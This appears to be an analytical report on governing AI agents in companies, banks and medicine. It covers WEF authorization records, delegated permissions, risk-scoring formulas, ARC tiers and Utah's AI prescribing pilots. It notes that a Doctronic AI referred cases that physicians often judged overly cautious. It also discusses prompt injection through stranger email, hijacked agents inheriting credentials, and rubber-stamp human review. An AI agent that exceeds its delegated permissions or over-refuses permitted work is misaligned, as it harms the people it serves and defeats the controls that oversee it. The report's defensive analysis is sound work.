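The Forum also wants companies to document a deployment's expected value, such as greater efficiency, a new capability or lower risk, before they commit to it. They can then compare that value with the cost of supervising the agent. This goes further than Singapore's framework, which gives little guidance on benefits. However, the playbook has no method for estimating the value, and none of the ACAP's seven sections is reserved for it.

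### What the record contains

An ACAP covers one deployment, so an agent that works in two departments may need two. Its sections are:

- **A. Identity and scope:** the agent's purpose, its limits and the person responsible for it.
- **B. Operating context:** the workflow, users, systems, types of data and legal jurisdictions.
- **C. Authority and consequential events:** what the agent may do, and where it must stop.
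- **D. Controls and enforcement:** the technical measures that hold it to those limits.
- **E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates:** the tests it must pass before release and before any increase in its powers.
- **F. Monitoring, incidents and change log:** what has happened since release.
- **G. Sign-offs and re-authorization:** who approved the deployment and when they must review it.

Section C sorts actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited. The agent can take permitted actions on its own, but conditional actions must first meet a requirement, such as a clerk's approval. A separate register lists "consequential events", which have significant legal, financial, safety or similar effects. For each one, the company records why it matters, whether it is reversible, what checkpoint applies, who approves it and how problems are escalated. The checkpoint can be ordinary code instead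 of a person, such as a rule that blocks payments to unknown accounts.

Every limit in section C needs a matching control in section D. This prevents the common failure of a company writing a sensible policy that its software does not enforce. Before release, engineers must show that the agent cannot bypass the controls in normal operation and that staff can pause it and revoke its access. No critical limit may depend only on supervision by another AI system.

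### Evidence before wider authority

An agent should start with few permissions and gain more in stages. At each stage, or "promotion gate", the company needs new test results, a stable record in live use, an updated ACAP and fresh signatures. The tests must cover both normal cases and unusual ones with serious consequences, and the results must come from the exact version in use. The World Economic Forum also wants evidence that the agent is useful, such as its accuracy compared with people's, the time it saves and its running costs. The agent's authority can also be reduced, for instance after an incident.

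The playbook sets no numerical thresholds, so one company could raise the invoice agent's limit after 50 correct payments and another after 5,000. After 3,000 payments without an error, a company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.1%, provided future invoices resemble past ones. Those 3,000 invoices might not include any forgeries, so to test whether the agent catches fraud, the company could separately require it to reject 300 realistic forgeries.

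### Three deployment contexts

Section B also assigns the deployment to one of three levels, according to which organizational boundaries the agent crosses:

| Level | Where agents operate | What the company can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inside one organization | Its own identity and access controls |
| 2 | Across organizations on one shared platform | The platform's rules |
| 3 | Across organizations and platforms | No central authority, so it needs stronger proof of identity and permission |

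The invoice agent is at level 1 while it works only with its own company's staff and systems. If it began settling disputed bills with suppliers' agents on a shared purchasing platform, it would move to level 2. At level 3, a buyer's agent and a seller's agent may have different spending limits and approval rules. The Forum calls conflicts between these limits and rules an unsolved problem and does not propose a way to resolve them.

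A level 1 deployment is not necessarily low-risk. The invoice agent still reads email from strangers, so an attacker can reach it without controlling any agent or crossing a platform boundary.

### Permissions when one agent calls another

When one agent calls another, the World Economic Forum limits the called agent to the permissions that both of them hold. In mathematical terms, this is the intersection of two sets. Suppose the calling agent may read and write, and the called agent may read and pay:

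{read, write} ∩ {read, pay} = {read}

For that task, the called agent may only read. It cannot pay because its caller has no authority to pay, and it cannot write because it has no write permission itself. If it passes the work to a third agent with permission to read, write and pay, that agent is also limited to reading.

The rule addresses what security researchers call the confused deputy problem, in which someone who lacks a permission gets a program to use its own permission on their behalf. *Proof-of-Continuity* (Gallo, 2026) gives a classic example. A user who had no right to change a protected file named it as the output file for a compiler, and the compiler used its own access to overwrite it.

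Gallo defines a permission as an operation on a particular resource. If one agent may read orders and the other may read bank statements, the intersection of their permissions is empty, even though both operations are reads.

Strict intersection can also block a sensible division of work. A company might split the invoice agent in two, so that one agent reads suppliers' emails and the other makes payments without seeing them. Under strict intersection, the second agent could not pay on the first's behalf, because the first cannot pay. Gallo's model can allow this division because a permission can cover what an agent may cause as well as what it does directly. The first agent could have permission to cause payment of a matched invoice up to $5,000 without access to the bank. The company would then have to define precisely which requests the second agent may turn into transfers.

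The Forum does not explain how conditional permissions combine. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) allows an agent that delegates work to remove permissions and add obligations, but not to add permissions or remove obligations. If the delegating agent needs approval for payments above $5,000 and the receiving agent needs it above $2,000, a $3,000 payment would therefore need approval.

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, examined three popular frameworks for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and found that none narrows permissions by default when one agent delegates to another. They then simulated a system with 8,100 possible actions. A hijacked agent that inherited its caller's full credentials could take all of them, while one with permissions narrowed to its task could take an average of 1.5. The reduction was this large mostly because each simulated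 task needed only one or two actions. The simulation shows that software can enforce narrow limits, adding only a few millionths of a second to each decision, but not that companies will choose the right limits. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells this kind of control.

The Forum warns that agents can together break a company's policy even when each complies with its own limits. It therefore treats agents that work together in one deployment as a single system with one ACAP, which must also specify each agent's role and tools.

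### Supervisors who approve by routine

Much of the record's protection depends on human review at checkpoints, which the World Economic Forum doubts will always work. Supervisors become less vigilant over time, agents may act faster than anyone can review, and some decisions are too complex for the reviewer to judge. Reviewers are also prone to automation bias, and in a busy workflow they may approve requests by routine.

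The Forum suggests rotating approvers, managing their attention, setting time limits for escalated cases and regularly testing reviewers on cases with known answers. It also recommends reserving human review for consequential events and showing reviewers where the agent is uncertain. It cites no studies of whether these measures work.

Testing reviewers is the most promising of these measures because it shows how often they miss forgeries. If a company adds 20 harmless imitation forgeries to a clerk's queue and the clerk approves six, the checkpoint is missing roughly 30% of them. Rotating reviewers has a drawback, since a clerk who has dealt with a supplier for years may notice an odd request that a newcomer would miss. Time limits need a safe default, so the agent should hold the payment if nobody answers.

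### Is there evidence that the record works?

Neither the Forum nor Capgemini has published a trial of the ACAP. The playbook draws on workshops, interviews and working-group meetings, but includes no company's results from before and after adopting the record. Its conclusion lists faster deployment and lower risk as outcomes the framework "is intended to deliver".

In *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority*, Duet (2026) argues for the ACAP using two experiments by the startup Andon Labs, in which AI agents managed a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's agent ordered large quantities of supplies that did not match its menu. Duet, who works for the Forum, blames unclear boundaries and weak oversight, but neither experiment tested an ACAP. Authorization limits the damage from an agent's poor judgement but does not improve that judgement. A spending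 limit, for example, would have reduced the café's waste, but the agent could still have bought the wrong ingredients within it.

The record also has little outside support. Genesys, a software company that contributed to the Forum's work, endorses it in *How CX leaders can scale agentic AI*, but the paper reports no measured results and promotes the company's own agent product. Capgemini has a commercial interest too, as its *Agentic control and management* advertises services to build, run and improve agents. These interests don't make the advice wrong, but a company should be wary of assuming that a longer process is safer.

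There is better evidence that companies need something like an ACAP. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and found few documented deployments that reliably meet three conditions: someone can trace each consequential action to a person, the action stays within what that person delegated, and the person can contest it afterwards. A company completing an ACAP would record much of the information needed to meet these conditions, but whether doing so changes what companies do is untested.

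### A record for the invoice agent

A short ACAP for the invoice agent might look like this, with invented figures:

| Section | Entry |
|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | Pays valid supplier invoices; does not negotiate or choose suppliers. Owner: head of accounts. |
| B. Operating context | Level 1. Uses the mailbox, orders, ledger and bank; handles confidential prices and account details. |
| C. Authority | **Permitted:** read orders, update the ledger, pay known accounts up to $5,000 each and $20,000 a day. **Conditional on a clerk's approval:** larger payments and new accounts. **Prohibited:** change stored bank details or its own limits. |
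| D. Controls | The bank's interface enforces the limits. Staff can revoke the agent's access immediately. |
| E. Evidence | Expected value: 60 clerk-hours saved a month. To raise the limit: 3,000 correct payments, and none of 300 test forgeries paid. |
| F. Monitoring | Log of every payment and approval; monthly test of the clerks with imitation forgeries. |
| G. Sign-offs | Finance director and head of accounts. Review every six months, and after any fraud, new tool or change of model. |

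The agent should not start with the $5,000 limit. The Forum advises companies to begin with work in which errors are minor and reversible, and paying a forger may be a serious error that can't be reversed. The first version of this record would therefore require a clerk to approve every payment, and the agent could pay without approval only after passing its first promotion gate.

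## Grading actions and scoring agents in banks and companies

The World Economic Forum asks a company to list an agent's consequential actions, but each company decides which ones count. Two banks could therefore describe the same agent differently. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a shared vocabulary so that banks, suppliers and regulators can compare agents. Hsu was formerly acting head of the agency that supervises US national banks. The draft draws on a working group at MLCommons, a nonprofit that runs AI benchmarks.

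US banks have little guidance specific to agents. In April 2026 the federal banking agencies left generative and agentic AI out of their guidance on model risk, which covers how banks check the models they rely on. Agents are spreading anyway, and the bank BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees are building them, according to Hsu and colleagues.

### What a reliability profile claims

A profile is a falsifiable claim that an agent works reliably at a stated level of autonomy, in a stated setting, for stated types of action and under stated controls. Hsu and colleagues call these four parts axes.

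The autonomy tiers run from T0 to T4 and depend partly on what happens when the agent can't continue. At T2, a person approves every material action. At T3, the agent handles the whole task but hands over to a person when it is uncertain or meets a defined trigger. At T4, nobody approves actions as they happen, software blocks anything outside the agent's limits, and the system must reach a safe state by itself if something fails. Settings alone don't determine an agent's tier, so an agent configured for T2 counts as T3 if the approval log shows that reviewers accept proposals by reflex.

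The setting, or "operational design domain", covers the use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and consequences of failure. Hsu and colleagues list 52 possible use cases, and an agent should detect when a request falls outside its own use case. For example, a market research agent should refuse to act on a margin call. The controls come from a catalogue of 55, including spending caps, approval gates and a tested off switch.

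One worked example is a coding agent at T2. It may read code, run tests, draft changes and submit them for review, but it may not merge or deploy them, alter access controls or read passwords. The claim expires after a month, or sooner if the model, tools or controls change materially.

Profiles also differ in the strength of their evidence. At Level 1, the bank compiles the profile from its own documents and settings without running any tests. At Level 2, it tests the agent itself, and at Level 3 an independent assessor runs the tests. If the evidence is at Level 3 for one axis and Level 1 for another, the overall level is 1. Some requirements are "floors", and good average results cannot make up for failing one. An agent that drafts reports on suspicious transactions fails if it invents a fact, however well it writes the rest. Hsu and colleagues deliberately provide no overall risk score.

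### The twelve classes of action

For the action axis, a bank sorts what an agent can do into twelve classes and states which of them it permits and which it prohibits:

| Class | Type of action | Example | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Read or retrieve | Querying transactions | Not applicable |
| A2 | Analyse or compute | Scoring or reconciling in memory | Not applicable |
| A3 | Draft for a person | Writing a memo or draft filing | Full |
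| A4 | Recommend or route | Suggesting how to resolve a case | Full |
| A5 | Write internally | Adding a case note or updating a customer record | Reversible |
| A6 | Submit or commit internally | Merging code or closing a case | Partial |
| A7 | Communicate externally | Notifying a customer | Hard to reverse |
| A8 | Transact within bounds | Blocking a card or placing a hold | Partial |
| A9 | Move funds | Releasing a wire transfer | Irreversible |
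| A10 | File with a regulator | Reporting suspicious activity | Irreversible, with legal effect |
| A11 | Change access or infrastructure | Altering permissions | Irreversible, and increases other risks |
| A12 | Delegate or create agents | Giving another agent credentials | Multiplies the agent's powers |

The order combines reversibility with consequence, so it does not follow either one exactly. Blocking a card (A8) is easier to reverse than notifying a customer (A7) but ranks above it. The top two classes rank highest because they can change what the agent can do next. An agent that can alter its own permissions could remove the limits on every other class.

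The invoice agent needs A1 to read orders, A2 to match them, A5 or A6 to update the ledger and A9 to pay. Its autonomy tier is T3 because it handles the whole task and hands over to a clerk at a defined trigger, the $5,000 limit. The company should prohibit A10 to A12, which the agent does not need.

Changing a supplier's stored bank details is dangerous but hard to classify, because it resembles the reversible record updates in A5. Staff can restore the old account number in seconds, but they can't undo payments already sent to the wrong account. A bank that permitted all of A5 because updating notes and tickets is harmless would also permit changes to bank details. The bank should either prohibit these changes explicitly or put them in a higher class.

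Like the Forum, Hsu and colleagues treat agents that work together as one system. If one agent retrieves data, another prepares a transaction and a third submits it, the profile should record the combined action and the bank should test the whole chain.

### Is a read-only agent safer than a wire-transfer copilot?

Hsu and colleagues conclude that, on the action axis alone, a fully autonomous read-only agent carries less risk than a copilot that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. The read-only agent changes nothing, like the overnight research agent described earlier, while a careless click on the copilot's draft could send money that the bank may never recover.

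The comparison depends on what the click does. If an employee copies the draft into a separate payment system, the copilot has only drafted something (A3), which is fully reversible. If the click makes the copilot's own tool release the money, the action belongs in A9. Both classes rank above reading, but only A9 makes the copilot much riskier.

The exception for data leaks matters more. Hsu and colleagues give no reversibility rating for reading because the action axis ignores leaks and thefts that result from security weaknesses, which are outside the profile's scope. They record data sensitivity separately and acknowledge that it can make a read-only agent materially riskier.

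That is a large exception, because a read-only agent can disclose what it reads even without an attacker. A copilot limited to $200 refunds has a smaller worst case than a read-only agent with access to every customer's account history. The original claim is convincing for an agent that reads public documents, but a bank can't assume it holds for one that reads customer files.

The autonomy tiers also handle read-only agents poorly. T0 covers systems that are "read-only or suggestion-only", with a person performing the actual task. An agent that searches customer files overnight with nobody watching could therefore get the lowest autonomy tier because it can only read, even though it works independently. Hsu and colleagues wanted to separate what an agent can do from how independently it works, but T0 partly recombines the two.

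### A single score from impact, autonomy and tools

A bank with a hundred agents can't tell from their profiles which to examine first. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) use a formula with three inputs to calculate a single number for this purpose.

Impact (I) runs from 1 to 10 and measures the greatest harm that a wrong or manipulated output could cause. Looking up information scores 1, and recommending something to a person with authority to act on it scores 5. Direct access to a trading or credit system without human confirmation scores 10. The head of the business line assigns the value, and the chief risk officer or a delegate countersigns it.

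Autonomy (A) runs from 1 to 5:

| Score | Human involvement |
|---|---|
| 1 | A person approves every action |
| 2 | A person can intervene before a time limit, after which the action goes ahead |
| 3 | A person reviews logs of the agent's actions each day |
| 4 | A person handles exceptions, but nobody reviews routine actions |
| 5 | Nobody reviews individual actions |

The impact and autonomy inputs overlap because the example for an impact score of 10 already assumes that no human confirms the action. An unsupervised trading agent therefore scores higher on both for the same missing safeguard.

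The third input is a tool score (T). Each tool that only reads internal data adds 0.5 and each that only reads external data adds 1. A tool that makes reversible changes adds 2.5, and one that makes irreversible changes adds 5. The total cannot exceed 20. If n₁ to n₄ are the numbers of tools of each type, the full formula is:

T = min(0.5n₁ + n₂ + 2.5n₃ + 5n₄, 20)

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

The highest possible score is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 20 = 38. An agent that scores 28.5 or more is in Tier 1, the highest risk. Tier 2 starts at 15.2, and anything lower is in Tier 3. Dayos numbers its tiers the other way, with the most dangerous tickets in Tier 3.

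The cap prevents a long list of harmless tools from dominating the score. Narayanan and Nagaraj give the example of a document indexer with 60 internal read-only tools, an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 1. Simply adding the tool weights to I × A would give 32, close to the scores of trading agents. With the cap and the weighting, the indexer scores 9.2 and stays in Tier 3.

They also claim to prove that the number of tools alone can never raise an agent's tier. This is true for the indexer but not for every agent. An agent in their inventory that values collateral has an impact of 7 and an autonomy of 3. Without tools, it would score 12.6 and be in Tier 3. Thirteen internal read-only tools would add 2.6 and raise its score to 15.2, the start of Tier 2.

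### The invoice agent's score

The invoice agent's impact is a matter of judgement. It moves real money without confirmation, but no more than $5,000 at a time, so 7 is a reasonable estimate. Its autonomy is 4, because a clerk handles large invoices and nobody reviews the rest. Its tools are an order database (0.5), a mailbox that receives outside email (1), a ledger (2.5) and a bank connection (5), so T is 9. The score is:

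R = 0.6 × (7 × 4) + 0.4 × 9 = 16.8 + 3.6 = 20.4

That puts the agent in Tier 2. Changing one input at a time shows what the score responds to:

| Change | Calculation | Score | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 × 28 + 3.6 | 20.4 | 2 |
| A clerk approves every payment (A = 1) | 0.6 × 7 + 3.6 | 7.8 | 3 |
| Nobody reviews any payment (A = 5) | 0.6 × 35 + 3.6 | 24.6 | 2 |
| The company rates impact at the maximum (I = 10) | 0.6 × 40 + 3.6 | 27.6 | 2 |

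Requiring approval for every payment has by far the largest effect, cutting the score by more than 60%. The formula gives the same reduction whether the clerk reads each request or clicks "approve" without looking. Hsu and colleagues' use of approval logs would help here, because a company could raise A again if the log showed that the clerk never rejected anything.

The lower tier also means less testing. Narayanan and Nagaraj require testing with prompt-injection attacks for Tier 1 agents, but only checks on the pattern of outputs for Tier 3 agents. If a clerk approves every payment, the invoice agent could avoid the prompt-injection test even though it reads email from strangers. A successful injection might then produce a convincing request that a busy clerk approves.

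The boundaries between tiers can be just as arbitrary. At the maximum impact, the agent scores 27.6 and remains in Tier 2. Giving it a tool that only drafts replies to suppliers would add 1.0 and move it to Tier 1.

### What happens when one agent fails

The word "recursive" in the title refers to a second part of the method, for agents that depend on one another. If an agent fails a test, software blocks every agent that uses its output, directly or through other agents. For instance, if the invoice agent relied on another agent to maintain supplier records and that agent failed a test, the software would block the invoice agent.

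Narayanan and Nagaraj simulated this with 17 invented agents. They made a trade-execution agent fail, and the software blocked the six agents downstream of it while the other ten continued. For reporting, each failed agent upstream adds 15 points to an agent's score and each blocked one adds 5. The score of an agent that formats reports rose from 4.8 to 29.8 because one agent upstream had failed and two were blocked. Its tier stayed the same, since the tier describes how much harm an agent could do, not whether its inputs are currently trustworthy.

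Blocking depends only on the connections between agents, so it works even if the risk scores are wrong. But it ignores how much each connection matters, so a payroll agent would stop if the agent that supplies its page headings failed a test.

### TrustX ARC and the highest-scoring dimension

The Responsible AI Institute, a nonprofit, takes a different approach to combining ratings in its *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*. An assessor scores an agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on twelve dimensions, which the Responsible AI Institute's *Why Is Agent Risk Classification So Important?* arranges in four groups:

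| Group | Dimensions | Example of a score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and decisions | Autonomy, decision scope, compounding of risk over time | Operating with no real-time oversight |
| Action and reach | Action authority, system reach, scale of potential harm | Full authority to execute transactions |
| Persistence and control | Memory, reversibility, control of other agents | Irreversible or cascading actions |
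| Data | Sensitivity, aggregation, routes by which data can leave | Access to regulated data |

The assessor also chooses one of the five user roles from Feng and colleagues' scheme. A checklist establishes whether the system counts as an agent, but the answer doesn't affect the tier. Extra risk factors, such as handling personal information, don't affect the tier either and only help to select controls.

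A single score of 3 puts the agent in Tier 3, the highest risk, and so does the observer role (L5). If the highest score is 2, the agent is in Tier 2. Tier 1 requires a score of 1 on every dimension, and a borderline agent at L3 or L4 moves up to Tier 2. ARC also averages the scores, with 1.5 as the boundary between low and medium risk, but the average can't change the result because any agent above 1.5 has at least one score of 2 or 3, which already rules out Tier 1.

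The institute defends this strictness by arguing that no number of low risks should offset a high one. It accepts that the rule might discourage useful but risky products, and mentions the UK health service's adoption of software that listens to medical appointments. It thinks finding a serious risk early gives developers time to add safeguards.

An agent can reach the top tier on any one of the twelve dimensions. Of the seven typical kinds of agent that the paper profiles, four are in Tier 3, three are in Tier 2 and none is in Tier 1. Even a tool that suggests the next line of code reaches Tier 2, because it stores information from the current session and has access to internal source code. A company that applied ARC to all its agents might find that most of them needed the same strict controls, which would not help it decide where to start.

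The profile for transaction agents also appears to be wrong. It describes agents that execute purchases and payments, yet scores them 1 for action authority, which means "read-only or advisory", when the rubric assigns a 3 to full transaction authority. It also rates their actions as fully reversible and confined to one internal system, neither of which fits a typical payment. Correcting the action authority score alone would move these agents from Tier 2 to Tier 3. As published, the profiles put agents that make payments in a lower tier than agents that only advise on decisions, which are in Tier 3 because they may use regulated data.

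Under ARC, the invoice agent is in Tier 3 because it executes transactions and connects to an outside bank, either of which would be enough. Controls for this tier include outside validation, continuous monitoring and possibly board approval, which seem excessive for an agent that pays $1,200 bills. Making a clerk approve every payment moved the agent to the lowest-risk tier under Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula, but it would not lower the ARC tier, because the agent would still connect to the bank.

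The fixed tier makes gradual changes harder to notice. The institute advises companies to reclassify an agent whenever its capabilities change, because many small, reasonable extensions can add up to a very different system. But the ARC result, like an autonomy certificate, would stay the same if the invoice agent's payment limit rose tenfold in small steps. To catch such a change, a company would have to track the twelve separate scores and the payment limit.

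### Why arithmetic on ranks can mislead

All these scales are ordinal, so an impact of 8 is worse than an impact of 2 but not necessarily four times as bad. Multiplying impact by autonomy counts it as four times as bad, which causes two problems.

Two agents can have the same product of impact and autonomy but very different risks. Suppose that a trading agent has an impact of 8 and an autonomy of 1, because it needs approval for every action, while an office assistant has an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 4. Both products are 8, so the agents get the same R if their tool scores are equal. Now suppose that an error by the trading agent costs $1 million unless its reviewer stops it, which happens 95% of the time, while an error by the assistant costs $1,000 and nobody reviews its work. The average loss per error is $50,000 for the trading agent and $1,000 for the assistant.

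The other problem is that relabelling the ranks can reverse the order of two agents. Narayanan and Nagaraj's inventory includes an agent that monitors limits on trading positions and one that calculates the bank's exposure to its trading partners. Suppose that the bank renumbered the top three impact levels from 8, 9 and 10 to 10, 12 and 14. The levels would keep their order and their descriptions:

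| Agent | Autonomy | Tool score | Original impact | Original score | Relabelled impact | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position monitor | 4 | 8.0 | 7 | 20.0 | 7 | 20.0 |
| Exposure calculator | 3 | 9.5 | 8 | 18.2 | 10 | 21.8 |

The change makes the exposure calculator rank as riskier than the position monitor, reversing the original order, although neither agent has changed. The original order came from a choice of numbers that the definitions do not justify. The weights of 0.6 and 0.4 are also choices, and Narayanan and Nagaraj say a real institution would need to calibrate the cap on tools against its own data.

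ARC largely avoids this problem because it uses only the highest score. Relabelling its three levels as 1, 5 and 40 on every dimension would leave each agent in the same tier, provided the rule referred to levels rather than numbers. ARC still treats a 3 for memory as being as serious as a 3 for irreversible actions. It also discards information, since an agent whose highest score is 2 gets the same tier whether it has one 2 or twelve.

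### Using a rough score to decide what to review first

A bank can't examine a hundred agents in one week, and without a common method it may start with whichever ones have the loudest critics. Even a rough score is useful if it helps the bank choose a better place to start.

The ranking of two agents is most reliable when one is at least as high as the other on every input. In the simulated inventory, each of the four Tier 1 agents matches or exceeds each of the six Tier 2 agents on impact, autonomy and tool score, so no relabelling that preserves the order of the ranks could put a Tier 2 agent above a Tier 1 agent. The order within Tier 2 is much less secure, because such relabelling could reverse 8 of the 15 pairs. Real agents may also be harder to separate than these, which Narayanan and Nagaraj invented to illustrate the method.

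The harm a wrong score can do depends on how the bank uses it. If the score only sets the order of reviews, an agent may wait a little longer for its review. But a wrong score could put a dangerous agent into use without the tests and safeguards it needs if the bank also uses the score to choose them. A bank can therefore justify using the formula to order its reviews, but it should choose safeguards based on the separate facts about each agent, such as whether it can move money or reads messages from strangers.

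### Do different assessors reach the same result?

No published evidence shows, for any of the three methods, that assessors agree with one another or that higher-rated agents cause more harm. Hsu and colleagues are the most explicit about this. They list reviewer consistency as an open research question, and they plan to test first whether two institutions describe the same agent in the same words. They also propose to stop if profiles prove too expensive or do not help with decisions.

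Narayanan and Nagaraj ran a simulation on artificial data to test how failures spread and whether software could detect changes in an agent's reasoning. They assigned the impact and autonomy scores themselves, so the simulation could not show whether those scores were right.

The Responsible AI Institute acknowledges that users may interpret ARC's dimensions differently, but does not report how much their interpretations vary. Its seven profiles are illustrations, not assessments of real systems. The institute's *TrustX for Finance* reports that U.S. Bank and NatWest are contributing examples from live deployments to a related programme, but gives no trial results. In November the Responsible AI Institute (2026) launched a laboratory to test the controls on autonomous AI. The laboratory's tests could show whether an agent stays within its limits, but validating the tiers would also require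 comparing them with later incidents.

Disagreement between assessors, like that in Cihon and colleagues' pilot, could easily change a decision. Under Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula, one assessor might give the invoice agent an impact of 7 and an autonomy of 4, for a score of 20.4. Another might give it an impact of 5 because the payments are small, and an autonomy of 3 because someone looks through the log each evening. That would lower the score to 12.6 and move the agent from Tier 2 to Tier 3. Before relying on the tiers, a company could have two people score the same 20 agents separately and count how often they choose the same tier.

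## Medical agents: a five-level scale and Utah's prescribing pilot

Banks and companies can mostly choose which of an agent's actions need a person's approval. Medical providers have less choice, because the law reserves acts such as prescribing for licensed professionals. An AI system needs an exemption to prescribe on its own, and Utah has started to grant temporary ones. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026, Journal of Medical Internet Research) proposes a scale for how much clinical authority such a system has.

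### Five levels and two boundaries

The levels run from A0 to A4. The examples here, which are not from the article, all concern a patient's blood-pressure drug:

| Level | Name | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Shows the doctor recent readings and the guideline |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommends renewing the prescription |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepares the renewal and waits for the doctor to approve it |
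| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Sends the renewal itself if the case meets set conditions |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Changes the drug and dose over months as the readings change |

Liu and Liu classify a task and an action within a particular workflow, so one product can have several levels at once. The same software might display readings (A0), wait for approval of a renewal (A2) and send appointment reminders on its own (A3).

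The step from A1 to A2 is called the action-enablement boundary. At A1, a doctor who agrees with the advice still has to write the order. At A2, the order is ready and takes effect once the doctor releases it, so the doctor's approval must be explicit, informed and specific to that case. This stricter requirement makes sense because a doctor who writes an order has a chance to notice a mistake that they might miss when approving one with a single click.

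The step from A2 to A3 is the delegation boundary. An A3 system may act without anyone first approving the specific case. The action is still at A3 if a doctor approved the general rules months earlier or reads the record the next morning. The same boundary applies in other fields. The invoice agent works at A2 when it waits for a clerk to approve a $7,000 payment. If it pays $1,200 without asking, it works at A3, even if the clerk reads the log every evening.

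The level does not depend on how much harm an action could do, so prescriptions for an acne cream and a heart drug can both be at A3. *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (Liu and Liu, 2026), a companion article about machines that act physically on patients, adds a test that would also suit prescriptions. A system must perform well, but its authority should also depend on whether people could recover from its failures. Staff should be able to detect a failure, interrupt it, and reverse it or compensate for it medically, and its consequences should have a limit.

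### Permissions, evidence and downgrades

In medicine, a scope of practice is what a nurse, pharmacist or doctor may legally do. Liu and Liu adapt this into an "automation scope of practice", which records what a system may do and under what conditions. An "autonomy safety case" links those permissions to evidence from the specific deployment and lists the remaining risks. Good results at one clinic would therefore not be enough to justify A3 at another with different patients.

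If a condition that supports the authority fails, the organization should withhold the action, lower its level or suspend it. *ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for coordinating hospital care, has more specific triggers. It grants autonomy separately for each combination of task, care-pathway version and hospital unit. A "circuit breaker" lowers that autonomy if, for example, the gap in results between groups of patients or the system's response time crosses a threshold. Utah's rule is simpler. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a severe adverse event, critical system failure or data breach immediately returns the newer pilots to full physician review, and the company must tell the state within 24 hours. That rule is hard to misread, but it takes effect only after something has gone badly wrong. Thresholds like ClinGuard's could catch a gradual decline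 in performance if they are set well.

Liu and Liu don't treat A4 as a goal, and they accept that some tasks should stay at A1 or A2. They leave independent evaluators to test whether different assessors would assign the same levels.

### How the Nolla pilot moves from A2 to A3

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a 12-month pilot in Utah in which its AI diagnoses acne and issues a patient's first prescription for it. It may prescribe only low-risk treatments that patients apply to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It must refuse or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. Physician oversight loosens in three stages, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*:

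| Patients | What a physician does | Level for issuing a prescription |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription before it goes out | A2 |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews the decisions afterwards | A3 |
| From 501 | Checks a weekly sample | A3 |

The level changes once, at the 101st patient, when the physician can no longer stop a bad prescription before it reaches a pharmacy. In Feng and colleagues' user roles, the physician goes from approver to something close to observer. The later move to sampling leaves the level at A3 but matters a good deal in practice, because if physicians read 10% of the prescriptions, a mistaken one has a 90% chance of escaping review.

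The action space stays the same throughout the pilot. The contract with Nolla, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), bars the company from using its exemption for any service outside its proposal, and changing the proposal requires a signed amendment. The AI prescribes from the same list to the 501st patient as to the first. Some other actions never needed approval, such as turning away ineligible patients, which the AI does automatically from the start. That action is therefore at A3 even while prescribing is at A2.

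The state's own account of the stages is stricter than Bruce's, which requires only a patient count to move on. The state says two physicians independently approve each prescription in the first stage. The company can apply to move on only after the physicians have agreed with the AI at least 95% of the time over "hundreds of cases", with no missed hard stops (rules that force the AI to halt). The last stage is a monthly audit of at least 10% of prescriptions instead of a weekly sample. Both accounts put the stages in the same order, so the levels don't change.

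### The earlier pilot for renewals

Utah's first prescribing pilot, with the company Doctronic, started in January 2026 and covers only renewals. The AI can renew 191 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed professional has already prescribed them. It can't start a treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Continue a treatment that a clinician chose | Diagnose and start a treatment |
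| Drugs | 191, including psychiatric drugs and birth control | A short list of acne treatments for the skin |
| Minimum before A3 | 250 prescriptions in a medication group | 100 patients, by Bruce's account |
| Price | $4 per renewal | From $4.99 a month |

The state considers starting a treatment a heavier responsibility than renewing one, and it is the bigger decision. But the renewal pilot looks more dangerous when you compare the worst mistakes, since a wrongly renewed heart drug can do more damage than an unsuitable cream. The state has already removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, from Doctronic's list.

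It also corrected a weakness in the staging. Doctronic could originally have advanced to the next stage after 250 prescriptions in total, little more than one per drug if spread evenly over 191 drugs. Now each group of medications must reach 250 separately, and the state must still approve the move.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* summarizes the results Doctronic published for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the physician wanted more information instead, a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The 97% figure favors the AI because only disputed cases got a second opinion, which could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Also sending some undisputed renewals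 to a second physician would have been a fairer check.

The AI referred the other 28% of cases to a physician, and physicians considered 31% of the referrals they assessed overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, said the company could tune the system to approve more. That change would spare patients some delay, but it might let through cases that the AI now stops. The earlier reviews would then describe a system no longer in use.

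These figures come from a small sample that Doctronic's own physicians reviewed, and the state has started an independent review. They are still more informative about renewals than the company's claim at launch that its AI matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026), because writing a treatment plan is a different task from renewing a prescription.

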